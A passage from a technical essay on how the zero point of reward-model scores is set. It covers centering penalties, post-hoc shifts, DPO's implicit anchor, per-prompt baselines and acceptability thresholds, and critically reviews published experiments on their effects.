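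Offsets would affect some selection methods more than others. Double reversed Thompson sampling, one of the paper's two new methods, draws a random score for each response from between its bounds and looks for one high and one low draw. If two responses have mean scores 2 points apart and the bounds extend 0.5 points either side, the better response always gets the higher draw. If offsets widen the bounds to 5 points either side, it does so only 68 percent of the time. The paper's other new method, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest possible score difference according to the bounds. Widening all the bounds equally would not change its choice, so offsets could affect it only through the covariance term.

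Another loss term partly counteracts centering. It pulls each head's parameters toward their random starting values to keep the heads from converging on one solution, but this also pulls each head toward its initial offset. The researchers weakened this pull over successive rounds, which would let the centering term have more influence later.

The two new methods produced good data. Reward models trained on DeltaUCB's pairs improved by 0.339 on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 0.278 for randomly chosen pairs. But the researchers tuned other settings, including β and the amount of past data used in each round, while keeping the centering coefficient at 0.01 in every experiment, so their experiments didn't measure how much of the gain depended on centering.

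The anchor also varied with the selection method, because the heads were centered on the pairs each method picked. On the judge's scale of 1 to 5, the responses picked by MaxMinLCB averaged 4.77, and those picked by double reversed Thompson sampling averaged 3.36. A score near zero would therefore tend to indicate a very good response in one run and a middling one in the other. The heads' scores should differ least near their own zero, so the same response could have low uncertainty under one ensemble and high uncertainty under the other.

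*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward model uncertainty, includes the same squared pair sum in its loss for ensembles of heads. It counts a prediction as confident only if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. Without a common zero, every head could rank every pair correctly and the ensemble could still have no confident predictions.

### Reward models from different developers

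A centering penalty doesn't help someone who combines already trained reward models from different developers. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead normalizes the scores separately for each prompt when choosing among a language model's candidate responses. It favors responses whose scores are both high and stable.

In its basic form, the method needs no common zero. A single reward model scores several reworded versions of each candidate, and the method penalizes a candidate if those scores vary. All the scores come from the same model and prompt, so they share one offset, which changes neither their spread nor the ranking of the candidates. Zou and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the rewards does not change their measure of risk.

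The issue returns when they combine three reward models to guard against the errors of any one. If v_m is the value that model m assigns to a candidate, the combined value is

−(1/γ) log[(1/M) Σ_m exp(−γv_m)].

For γ close to zero this is nearly the mean, and for large γ it is nearly the minimum. In between, it gives each model a weight proportional to exp(−γv_m), so models with lower values count for more. If three models agree about a candidate except that one has an offset of −3, that model gets 91 percent of the weight at γ = 1. Without normalization, the model with the lowest zero would largely decide the outcome.

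To prevent this, they shift and rescale each model's scores for every prompt before combining them. They say they do this because the models' scales differ, but a shift computed from a model's own scores for a prompt also removes its prompt offset. However, the zero now depends on the candidates in the pool, so adding a poor candidate can change which of two better ones wins, as response Z did earlier.

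In tests with the three reward models, the best version of the method won on 296 of 500 prompts, tied on 168 and lost on 36 against a baseline that chose the highest average score. The comparison covers the whole method, so the normalization's share of the improvement is unknown.

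## Does centering make the reward model better or worse?

A post-hoc shift doesn't change how well a reward model ranks responses. A centering penalty can improve or worsen ranking because it changes what the model learns. In published experiments, one group found gains on hard comparisons and losses on easy ones, another found no effect, and a third found that performance fell as the penalty grew.

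If a reward model trained with a centering penalty ranks responses to a prompt differently from one trained without it, the penalty must have changed the differences between the responses' scores, through the weights that all the scores share. Moving the zero point can't change the ranking by itself, because it adds the same offset to every response's score.

### Gains from a batch-level penalty

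Hong and colleagues make the most detailed case for a benefit. Their batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization adds this term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

λ [(1/2B) Σᵢ (r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) + r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))]².

B is the number of pairs in a batch and λ is the coefficient. The researchers wanted to prevent overoptimization, by which they mean a reward model improving on familiar data but stagnating or getting worse on new data.

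They trained reward models on 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, with two responses per prompt. They used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges so they could label new responses cheaply. The four test sets combined either training prompts or new prompts with responses from either the language models that wrote the training responses or four other models. They measured accuracy on pairs for the set with training prompts and the original response models. For the other three sets, they ranked four responses per prompt and computed Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

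| Reward model | Familiar prompts and sources (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New sources (τ) | New prompts and sources (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.813 → 0.813 | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.842 → 0.842 | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.848 → 0.849 | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.850 → 0.854 | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

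*Plain Bradley-Terry loss → with the penalty at λ = 0.001.*

Before rounding, 15 of the 16 figures went up. The gains are small. An increase of 0.02 in τ means about one more correctly ordered pair in a hundred. The gains are larger on new data than on familiar data, as the researchers expected, and larger for the 3B models than for the smaller ones.

The effect looks different on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates the content of an answer from its style. The better answer has the more appealing style in easy pairs, the same style as the worse answer in normal pairs, and the less appealing style in hard pairs. Hong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 80,000 preference pairs published by Skywork, an AI developer, and compared the results with Skywork's own reward model.

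| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Skywork's model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

*Accuracy on RM-Bench, in percent.*

The paper reports a gain of more than 5 percent on complex tasks. Hard accuracy rose by 7.9 points at the largest coefficient and by 4.3 points at the one the researchers chose for policy training. But easy accuracy fell by almost as much, and overall accuracy stayed at about 70 percent. The penalized models apparently gave less weight to style, which improves accuracy when style favors the worse answer but reduces it when style favors the better one.

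Skywork trained the plain model separately, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap between it and the other models. The three penalized models don't have this problem, and their accuracy on hard pairs rises steadily from 47.9 to 55.7 as the coefficient grows. Hong and colleagues care most about these pairs because RM-Bench's creators found that accuracy on them best predicts how well a policy trained on the reward model will perform.

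### The argument from representation lengths

Hong and colleagues trace overoptimization to the lengths, or norms, of the model's internal representations. Their reward head has no bias term, so a score is

r = w·h = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos ψ,

where ψ is the angle between the weights w and the representation h. In their runs, ‖w‖ stayed close to its starting value of 1. The head's gradient is proportional to the prediction error times the distance ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖. Early in training the distance is small, and later the error is small, so the head never moves far.

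The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as score gaps widen, so with ‖w‖ fixed, the representations must change to widen them. The distance between h⁺ and h⁻ grew during training and varied more from pair to pair. The researchers compare this to image classifiers that become overconfident because their outputs keep growing. With the penalty, the norms ‖h‖ stayed in a more consistent range across the training data and the four test sets.

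The step from distances to norms is weak because two representations can move apart by pointing in different directions, without either getting longer. For the 3B Llama model, the plotted norms range from about 90.75 to 92.75, a spread of about 2 percent. Making a representation 2 percent longer turns a score of 3 into 3.06, which would rarely change a ranking. Steadier norms may accompany better generalization, but they probably don't cause much of it.

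Effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of representations uses, suggests that the penalty changed the representations more deeply. For Skywork's plain model it was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, while for the penalized model it was 33.5 and 33.6. Hong and colleagues read the plain model's increase as a sign of overfitting. A post-hoc shift would leave effective rank unchanged because it doesn't change h.

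### Scores of 100 and −100

A penalty on the batch mean shouldn't restrain extreme scores, because scores of 100 and −100 cancel. Hong and colleagues argue that it does, but their gradient doesn't match their published penalty. For a score r in a batch of B scores with mean r̄, they give a derivative of r/B, while the derivative of the published penalty is r̄/B.

The formula r/B belongs to a different penalty, the mean of the squared scores:

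(1/2B) Σ r² = r̄² + variance of the scores.

Scores of 100 and −100 have a squared mean of 0 but a mean square of 10,000. If the training code squares each score before averaging, the experiments tested a penalty on the scale of the scores as well as their offset. With unanimous labels and freely adjustable scores, such a penalty would limit the gap between the two scores in a pair to about 5.8 at λ = 0.001 and 3.9 at λ = 0.01. That would be consistent with the larger effects at the larger coefficient.

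Those effects are puzzlingly large if the code follows the published formula. Once the average score is zero, the penalty acts only on the chance variation of batch means, which amounts to a weight of λ/(4B) on the variance of the pair sums. With λ = 0.001 and the paper's batches of 128 pairs, that weight is about 0.000002, roughly 5,000 times smaller than in the pair-level penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues. The researchers split each batch across several processors. If each processor computed the penalty on its own share of the pairs, the weight would be larger, but still only 0.00025 with one pair per processor.

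The plotted rewards aren't enough to tell which penalty the code used. In the policy runs with 3B reward models, average rewards covered nearly as wide a range with the penalized model as with the plain one, so the scale barely changed. In the runs with 8B models, rewards lay between about −11 and −5 with Skywork's model and between about −1 and 1 with the penalized model. The second range is about a third as wide, which a shift alone can't explain. However, the two 8B models came from different developers, and the policies trained on them also differed.

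The ablation over λ doesn't answer the question either, because it varies only the strength of one penalty. A direct test would train one model with the squared mean and another with the mean square.

### Other losses that fix the zero

Two of the losses that Hong and colleagues used as baselines also fix the zero, although the researchers chose them for other reasons. One adds

−log σ(r(x, y⁺)) − log σ(−r(x, y⁻))

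to the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes preferred responses above zero and rejected ones below it. For a pair with a fixed difference, this term is lowest when the two scores are opposite. It is 1.44 for scores of 2 and 1, and 0.95 for scores of 0.5 and −0.5.

The other baseline divides the score difference by √(r(x, y⁺)² + r(x, y⁻)²) before applying the logistic function. Scores of 2 and 1 then give 0.447, and scores of 0.5 and −0.5 give 1.414, so this loss also favors pairs centered on zero.

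Both losses did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry loss for all four models in all four settings, and the second was always the worst of the five losses. Fixing the zero point of the scores is therefore not enough to improve a reward model. The other effects of these losses probably made the models worse. The first rewards larger gaps between scores more strongly than Bradley-Terry does, and the second ignores the scale of the scores.

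A hinge loss, by contrast, stops pushing a pair's scores apart once their gap reaches a set margin, so it limits the growth of the scores but doesn't center them. It beat the plain loss in 5 of the 16 comparisons, and all 5 were with the Llama models. Limiting growth may help in some cases, but the batch-level penalty gave more consistent gains.

### Policies trained on the penalized models

Hong and colleagues trained their policies with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which is unaffected by offsets, so their better policies don't show that the offset mattered. RLOO compares each response's score with the average score of the other samples for the same prompt. They drew two samples per prompt, so the update used only the difference between the two scores, and global and prompt offsets canceled exactly.

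In the first experiment, ArmoRM scored the policies during training. The policy trained with the penalized 3B reward model kept improving its scores, while the scores of the policy trained with the plain one leveled off in the second half of training. The second experiment used the 8B reward models and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model and the win rates are adjusted for length.

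| Policy (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | Average length | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59 |
| Trained on Skywork's plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41 |
| Trained on the penalized reward model | 1,337 | 9.02 |

The paper reports a relative gain of 7 percent, which is 0.61 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 9 percent has a standard error of up to about one point, and the gain could be due to chance. The reduction in length is too large to be due to chance. The final policy's output is 40 percent shorter than that of the policy before reinforcement learning, and 39 percent shorter than that of the policy trained on the plain reward model.

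A reward model that gives less credit to style, as the RM-Bench results suggest, explains the shorter answers better than the KL penalty does. Both policies used β = 0.05, so the KL penalty counted for more in the run with the penalized reward model if that model's scores had a smaller scale. But a stronger KL penalty keeps a policy closer to the model it started from, which wrote long answers, and the policy trained with the penalized reward model moved much further from that length than the other one did.

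### Losses from a pair-level penalty

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *BaseReward* that a centering penalty made their reward model worse. They were looking for the best way to build a reward model that scores answers about images as well as text. Their default setup used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and about 200,000 preference pairs from several public datasets. Their penalty, like that of Eisenstein and colleagues, squares the sum of each pair's scores.

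They raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.1 and plotted performance on several metrics. It generally declined as the coefficient grew, so they left the penalty out of their final model, which they trained on 2.8 million pairs. They show the decline in a graph, with no table of values or measure of variation between runs.

Other results in the paper suggest caution about small differences. On VL-Reward Bench, a benchmark of image questions, overall accuracy was 71.2 percent with a linear reward head and 76.5 with a two-layer head that uses the SiLU activation function. It fell to 71.4 with three layers and 69.1 with four, then rose to 73.5 with five. This irregular pattern is probably partly due to luck in individual runs. A steady decline across several coefficients and metrics is harder to attribute to luck than any single comparison.

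Zhang and colleagues also tried dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length to counter a bias toward long answers, but this didn't improve performance either. The division makes the loss depend on any constant added to all the raw scores. For example, adding 10 to the raw scores of a 100-token answer and a 400-token answer raises the divided scores by 2.17 and 1.67, which favors the shorter answer by half a point. The preference labels therefore help determine the zero of the raw scores, even without a centering penalty.

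### No measurable effect, and no comparison

Xie and colleagues tested Hong and colleagues' penalty with gemma-2b-it, a small language model, and 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 | 72.25 |
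| With the batch-level penalty | 95.25 | 40.35 | 78.92 | 74.40 | 72.23 |
| With label smoothing | 93.85 | 37.72 | 75.95 | 72.28 | 69.95 |

The penalty left the average practically unchanged, though this doesn't rule out a modest effect. In a separate test with five seeds per method and half the data, the average difference between the plain loss and the researchers' own method had a standard error of 0.61 points, which implies chance differences of about 1.4 points between single runs. Label smoothing, which limits how far scores move apart without fixing the zero, lowered the average by 2.3 points, so restraining the scores doesn't always help.

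The null result is also consistent with the RM-Bench results, where overall accuracy didn't change either. A model that relies less on style could gain on some RewardBench pairs and lose on others. Xie and colleagues ran RM-Bench only to compare their method with the plain loss, so they didn't check whether the penalty lowered accuracy on easy pairs and raised it on hard ones in their models too.

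*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* says that the pair-level penalty helps separate good answers from bad ones more clearly. Its reward model, built on Qwen3-4B, correctly ranked 98.89 percent of 14,181 pairs of mathematical solutions. On pairs from the MATH-500 benchmark, its accuracy was 81.37 percent, compared with 72.67 percent for GPT-4.1 and 48.45 percent for Qwen3-4B before reward training. But these comparisons measure the benefit of reward training as a whole, and none of the ablations removes the centering penalty. They only remove parts of the reward that the policy receives.

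The paper's evidence for better separation is a plot of all the preferred and rejected scores, pooled across prompts. Removing prompt offsets can improve such a plot without improving any ranking. In the earlier example, one model scored the cooking answers 7 and 6 and the programming answers −1 and −4. When pooled, the preferred scores are 7 and −1 and the rejected scores are 6 and −4, so the two groups overlap. Centering each pair gives preferred scores of 0.5 and 1.5 and rejected scores of −0.5 and −1.5, which don't overlap, but the model already ranked both pairs correctly before centering.

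Clearer separation was still useful in that project, because the researchers clipped the scores to the range −3.5 to 3.5 and rounded them to one of eleven levels before training a policy. Offsets that vary by prompt would have put equally good answers at different levels.

Hugging Face refers readers to pull request 1932, which added TRL's version of the penalty, for reference results. The documentation recommends a coefficient but gives no accuracy figures, so the recommendation is not evidence that centering improves a reward model.

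### Why the results differ

The strength and form of the penalty probably explain much of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues' coefficient of 0.001 corresponds to 0.00025 on the squared mean pair sum, while Zhang and colleagues used coefficients up to 0.1, 400 times as large. The pair-level penalty also acts on differences between prompts, which a batch mean largely averages out. In the earlier example of a model whose only input is detail, a pair-level coefficient of 0.1 shrank the gap between good and bad answers by 78 percent.

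That example also shows how the same penalty could help in one study and hurt in another. A penalty on pair sums lowers the weight on features that distinguish answers within a prompt but also vary between prompts. This may help the model rank hard pairs if the feature is a shortcut, such as length or formatting, but the model loses useful information if the feature reflects real quality. Zhang and colleagues' data mixed several kinds of image tasks, whose typical answers may differ a lot, so a pair-level penalty could have suppressed more useful variation, though their experiments don't test this directly.

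The reward head may also matter. Xie and colleagues' formula for the score includes a bias term, and Hong and colleagues' formula doesn't. With a bias term, training can satisfy a batch-level penalty almost entirely by changing the bias, which leaves the differences between scores unchanged. This would explain why two of the four RewardBench categories were identical to two decimal places. Without a bias term, the shift has to come from weights that also affect rankings. The two-layer head in *BaseReward* can make the relation between representations and scores nonlinear, so the penalty's effect is harder to predict.

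Every study also used different base models and data. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that changing the base model can improve performance by up to 14 percent over the most common choice. Most effects attributed to centering are much smaller, so comparing scores between studies tells us little about the penalty.

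### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies compares the pair-level and batch-level penalties on the same model and data. The comparison would need several seeds, and coefficients that put equal weight on the mean pair sum. Adding a penalty on each score separately would show whether the gains on hard pairs come from limiting the scale. Training each version with and without a bias term would test the reward-head explanation.

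The pair-level penalty also needs to be tested separately on RM-Bench's hard and easy pairs. Zhang and colleagues used that benchmark for other parts of their study, but they describe the penalty's effect only as a general decline. If accuracy rose on the hard pairs and fell on the easy ones, their results would be closer to Hong and colleagues' than they appear.

A useful control for policy training would be to multiply the plain reward model's scores by a constant to match the spread of the penalized model's scores. This wouldn't change any ranking, but it would give the KL penalty the same relative weight in both runs. If the policy trained on the penalized model still wrote shorter answers, the difference would have to come from which answers the reward model prefers and the relative strengths of those preferences.

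## What does the new zero mean?

A centered score compares a response with the anchor the developer chose. A positive score means the response scored above the anchor, which may be good or bad. If two developers center the same reward model on different anchors, the same response can have a positive score under one and a negative score under the other.

### Four anchors on one prompt

Suppose a reward model scores five responses to one prompt. It gives 4 to a human-written demonstration, 3 and 1 to the preferred and rejected responses in a preference pair, and 2 and 0 to two samples from the reference policy. The table shows the centered scores under four anchors, including the one built into direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method explained below.

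| Anchor | Raw score that becomes zero | Demonstration | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 4 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of the policy's samples | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| DPO's implicit anchor (β = 1) | 1.43 | 2.57 | 1.57 | −0.43 |

With the demonstration as the anchor, a positive score means that a judge would probably prefer the response to the demonstration. The preferred response's score of −1 corresponds to a 27 percent chance of being preferred to the demonstration. The zero point depends on who wrote the demonstration. Against a weaker one with a raw score of 2.5, the same response would score 0.5.

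When the midpoint is the anchor, the signs of the pair's own scores show only which response won. A positive score for any other response means a judge would prefer it to a randomly chosen member of the pair more than half the time. The anchor therefore depends on which responses the dataset pairs. If the judge had compared the preferred response with the demonstration instead, the midpoint would have been 3.5 and the same response would have scored −0.5.

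If the anchor is the average score of the reference policy's samples, a response with a positive score beats that average but may still lose to most of the samples. For example, if four samples score 3, 3, 3 and −9, their average is 0. A response that scores 1 is above average, but a judge would prefer it to a randomly chosen sample only 34 percent of the time.

The same margin above the policy's average score can also correspond to different ranks on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) compared the scores and ranks of 100 reference-policy responses to each of ten prompts, and the relation between the two varied by prompt.

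This anchor changes with the policy. If a developer recomputes it after training and two new samples score 4 and 2, the preferred response's centered score drops from 2 to 0. The anchor also depends on the choice of reference policy. In the HelpSteer filtering experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski usually averaged the scores of twelve reference responses per prompt, six from a Qwen model and six from a Llama model. For one Skywork reward model, using only the six Llama responses changed a quarter of the selected responses, but the average helpfulness of the selection hardly changed.

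### The anchor built into DPO

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy π itself serves as the reward model, with scores

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

A response scores zero if the trained policy and the reference policy are equally likely to write it, and above zero if training has made it more likely. Since the policy's probabilities sum to one, its scores for any prompt satisfy

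Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) = 1.

To put an ordinary reward model's scores on this scale, a developer would subtract

β log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

This amount is a log-mean-exp, the logarithm of the average exponentiated score over the reference policy's responses. If the two samples in the example represent everything the reference policy writes, the amount is log((e² + e⁰)/2) = 1.43 at β = 1, and the preferred response gets 2 − 1.43 = 0.57. The best policy would then be e^0.57, or about 1.8, times as likely as the reference policy to write that response.

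Rafailov and colleagues show that this choice of zero doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can learn. Reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt are equivalent, in that they give the same preferences and best policy, so training only has to find one of them. Subtracting the log-mean-exp from any reward function gives an equivalent one that can be written in DPO's form, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability. No other equivalent reward function satisfies the condition, because adding f(x) to the scores would multiply the sum by exp(f(x)/β), which equals one only when f(x) is zero.

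DPO meets this condition exactly, even on new prompts, whereas a centering penalty meets its own condition only approximately and mainly on training prompts. But DPO's zero depends on β. At β = 0.1 the preferred response would score 1.07, because the anchor is close to the reference policy's best sample. At β = 10 it would score 1.95, because the anchor is close to the average.

Averages of DPO's scores are easy to misread because their sign depends on which policy produced the samples. Over the reference policy's samples, the average is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive. Over the trained policy's own samples, it is β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is never negative, however bad the responses become.

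Rafailov and colleagues describe the human-written baselines in earlier work as essentially one-sample estimates of DPO's normalizing term. The estimate works only if people write much as the reference policy does. In the example, the demonstration scores 4, but the normalizing term is 1.43.

### One zero for many prompts

A positive score is less informative when the anchor is an average over many prompts, as in a post-hoc shift. The shift leaves each prompt's offset in place, so a response with a positive score may still score below the demonstration for its own prompt.

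Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much scores differ between prompts in the validation set of HelpSteer2, a later dataset with two rated responses per prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variance in people's helpfulness ratings, but for 45 to 64 percent of the variance in the scores of three reward models trained on preferences. The sign of a globally centered score therefore depends partly on the prompt. If the scores follow a normal distribution centered on zero, two responses to the same prompt will have the same sign 65 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the prompt made no difference.

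### Subtracting a baseline for each prompt

A separate anchor for each prompt avoids this problem. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues used the average score of up to five responses from the supervised model as the anchor during PPO. A positive reward then meant that the policy's response scored above the supervised model's average for that prompt.

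They trained Llama 7B policies on four tasks: helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, summarization and a safety dataset. On every task, GPT-4 preferred these policies' answers more often than those of policies trained with ordinary PPO, by 7 to 27 percentage points. About half to two-thirds of the comparisons were ties.

More baseline responses generally helped. When people judged the cases that GPT-4 couldn't decide, the margin over PPO in summarization was 3 points with one baseline response, 15 with three and 28 with five. A single response is a noisy baseline. In the example prompt, the preferred response would get 1 if the baseline were the first sample and 3 if it were the second.

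A baseline for each prompt can't change the best policy under the KL-regularized objective, so the gains must have come from easier training or from other changes. One such change was a rescaling step. Shen and colleagues multiplied the centered reward by

λ = (running mean of the raw scores) / (running mean of the centered rewards),

which brings the offset back. Suppose the policy's raw scores average 3 and the baseline responses average 1. The centered rewards average 2, so λ is 1.5. Adding 10 to every raw score leaves the centered rewards unchanged but raises λ to 6.5, which makes the final rewards more than four times as large relative to the KL penalty. If the policy averaged −3 and the baseline −5, λ would be −1.5, and the published formula would reward the policy for getting worse. The experiments don't separate the effect of the baseline from that of the rescaling.

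Shen and colleagues also found that their method helped most on prompts where the supervised model's answers had scored low, which they took to be the harder prompts. But a low average score can also come from a low prompt offset. The finding is difficult to reconcile with their theoretical analysis, in which the method gives harder prompts less weight.

### Bad answers above zero

Centering can't show whether an answer is acceptable. Suppose two answers to a medical question are both dangerously wrong, and judges prefer the more polite one 73 percent of the time. Suppose also that two answers to another question are both excellent, and judges prefer the clearer one equally often. Centering each pair on its midpoint gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5 in both cases, so the more polite dangerous answer scores above zero and the less clear excellent answer scores below it.

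*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, traces this limit to the Bradley-Terry loss, which only concerns which response to a prompt should score higher. Asking judges how much better one response is doesn't remove the limit. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and learn thresholds that separate the labels. The thresholds apply to the difference between two scores, so any constant added to both still cancels, and a response labeled "significantly better" than another can still be terrible.

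Often, every response to a prompt is good or every response is bad. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated six responses to each of 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. All six responses passed on 218 prompts, and all six failed on 54. Subtracting each prompt's typical score treats these two groups alike. When the researchers kept the top-scoring 30 percent of all responses, this centering lowered the share of kept responses that passed by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the reward model. The 218 prompts where every response passed had enough responses to fill the whole selection.

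### Filtering at a threshold

A developer who wants good training data might keep every response that scores above zero. After a post-hoc shift by m, this means keeping every response with a raw score above m, so the reference set determines how strict the filter is.

The same threshold can be much stricter on one dataset than on another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept about 30 percent of the responses in one half of HelpSteer's validation set. Those thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent on the other half, but 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models.

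Part of the increase may be real, because the responses kept from HelpSteer2 had about the same average ratings as those kept from HelpSteer. But for every model, the share of kept responses rated below 2 out of 4 for helpfulness rose, from 0.4–3.1 percent to 3.4–8.5 percent, so a developer using the threshold to filter out poor responses would have kept more of them.

It is less clear how much such differences affect the model trained on the data. In a preliminary test, policies trained on responses selected by raw scores did about as well as those trained on responses selected by centered scores, but the test was too insensitive to show that the two selections are equally good.

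### Averaging across prompts

Offsets cancel when one reward model scores two policies on the same prompts, but not when the prompts differ. In the earlier example, one reward model gave cooking answers an average score of 6.5 and programming answers −2.5. If programming questions rose from 20 to 60 percent of a chatbot's traffic, its average score would fall from 4.7 to 1.1 even if every answer were as good as before.

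Prompt length can have a similar effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts in HelpSteer2 at the median length. All 17 scoring models they tested scored responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while people rated the two groups of responses about equally helpful.

They also tested whether a leaderboard could be distorted by evaluating language models on different prompts. They gave five language models different mixes of prompts in 20 random assignments. The ranking by average raw score differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 assignments, depending on the reward model. Centering the scores for each prompt had no clear effect on how well the rankings agreed with those of a 70-billion-parameter judge. Evaluating every language model on the same prompts is a more reliable solution.

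*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), which describes the training of a Chinese chatbot, reports the same difficulty in practice. The reward model's scores varied so much between prompts and tasks that a high score didn't reliably indicate a good response. Absolute ratings could add the missing information. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiments, reward models that also learned each prompt's average rating selected more helpful responses than matched models that didn't.

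### Stopping when an answer is good enough

Best-of-n selection wastes computation if the first few responses are already good, so a developer might stop sampling as soon as one scores above zero. With ordinary centering, the developer could end up accepting a bad answer to a hard prompt and could keep rejecting excellent answers to an easy one.

A rule for deciding whether to keep sampling doesn't need a meaningful zero if it compares responses to the same prompt. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) gives each prompt its own distribution of scores. A developer can use that distribution to estimate whether another sample is likely to beat the best response so far, though the best response may still be unacceptable.

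In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) make zero the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable responses by changing what judges can choose. Besides picking a response, a judge can reject all of them. Economists call such a choice an outside option. With its score fixed at zero, the chance that a judge picks response i out of J is

exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / [1 + Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ))],

where the 1 stands for the option to reject, since e⁰ = 1. R is therefore the log odds of choosing the response over rejecting everything, and the choices determine its zero as well as the differences.

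If two poor answers score −1 and −2, judges reject both 67 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for two excellent answers that score 3 and 2. The gap within each pair is 1, so ordinary preference labels couldn't distinguish the two cases.

Rho and Lee let the standard for acceptance vary by prompt, because people may tolerate small errors in a story but not in a factual answer. A positive score means a response is good enough for its own prompt, so a story with a score of 2 isn't necessarily better than a factual answer with a score of 1.

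The zero also depends on how the developer handles the data. If they remove half of the rejections to balance the dataset, every learned score rises by log 2, or about 0.69, and some unacceptable responses move above zero. Rho and Lee note that the public dataset HelpSteer2-Preference had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but its developers discarded those examples before training.

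### Testing the outside option

Rho and Lee tested the idea on a small language model that continued movie reviews. They used a sentiment classifier in place of human judges and counted a continuation as acceptable if the classifier rated it more likely to be positive than not. For each of 12,000 prompts, they added random noise to the scores to simulate a judge either choosing one of two continuations or rejecting both. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and held out the other 2,000 for evaluation.

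Best-of-n selection was still unreliable even with a meaningful zero. As n increased from 1 to 32, the selected continuations improved on average, but the number of unacceptable ones scoring above zero rose from 104 to 210. Picking the highest of many imperfect scores favors responses that the reward model overrates.

Rho and Lee therefore raised the threshold as the number of samples grew. Suppose 95 percent of responses to hard prompts score below zero. With 32 samples, the chance that all 32 score below zero is only 19 percent. For all 32 to fall below the threshold 95 percent of the time, the threshold must rise to about the 99.8th percentile of scores on hard prompts. In their experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for 4 samples and 0.75 for 32. Checking after 16 samples and again after 32 cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, with a small loss in average quality.

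These results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The simulated judges chose exactly as the model assumes, but real people may be less consistent about what they accept. The paper's figures also don't fully agree. It reports testing 1,000 prompts, but 210 false acceptances at the stated precision of 88 percent would require 1,750 accepted responses.

Another solution is to judge acceptability with a separate check and use centered scores only to compare responses that got the same result. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, trained agents to fix software bugs. An attempt scored 1 if its code passed the tests and 0 if it failed. The model being trained then compared failed attempts at the same task, and the researchers turned its judgments into centered bonuses between −0.15 and 0.15. Even the best failure scored at most 0.15, so it always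 ranked below a success. In the main comparisons on two software benchmarks, this method raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points over training on test results alone.

### When any zero will do

This doesn't make centering a mistake. If a developer uses only score differences within a prompt, the zero is a convention, like sea level in measurements of height. Best-of-n selection, for example, gives the same result with any of the four anchors in the first table.

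A stated anchor also makes scores easier to interpret. A raw score of 3 means little to anyone who doesn't know the model. A score of −1 relative to the demonstration for the same prompt means the response has a 27 percent chance of being preferred to that demonstration, if the model's probabilities are accurate. The score is useful only if the developer records which demonstration it refers to.

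The same applies to monitoring. A developer can store a fixed set of prompts with reference responses and score the policy's new answers to those prompts after each stage of training. The average centered score then shows how far above or below the reference responses the reward model rates the new answers. Changes in that average from one stage to the next don't depend on the anchor, because the constant subtracted from each prompt's scores stays the same and cancels.
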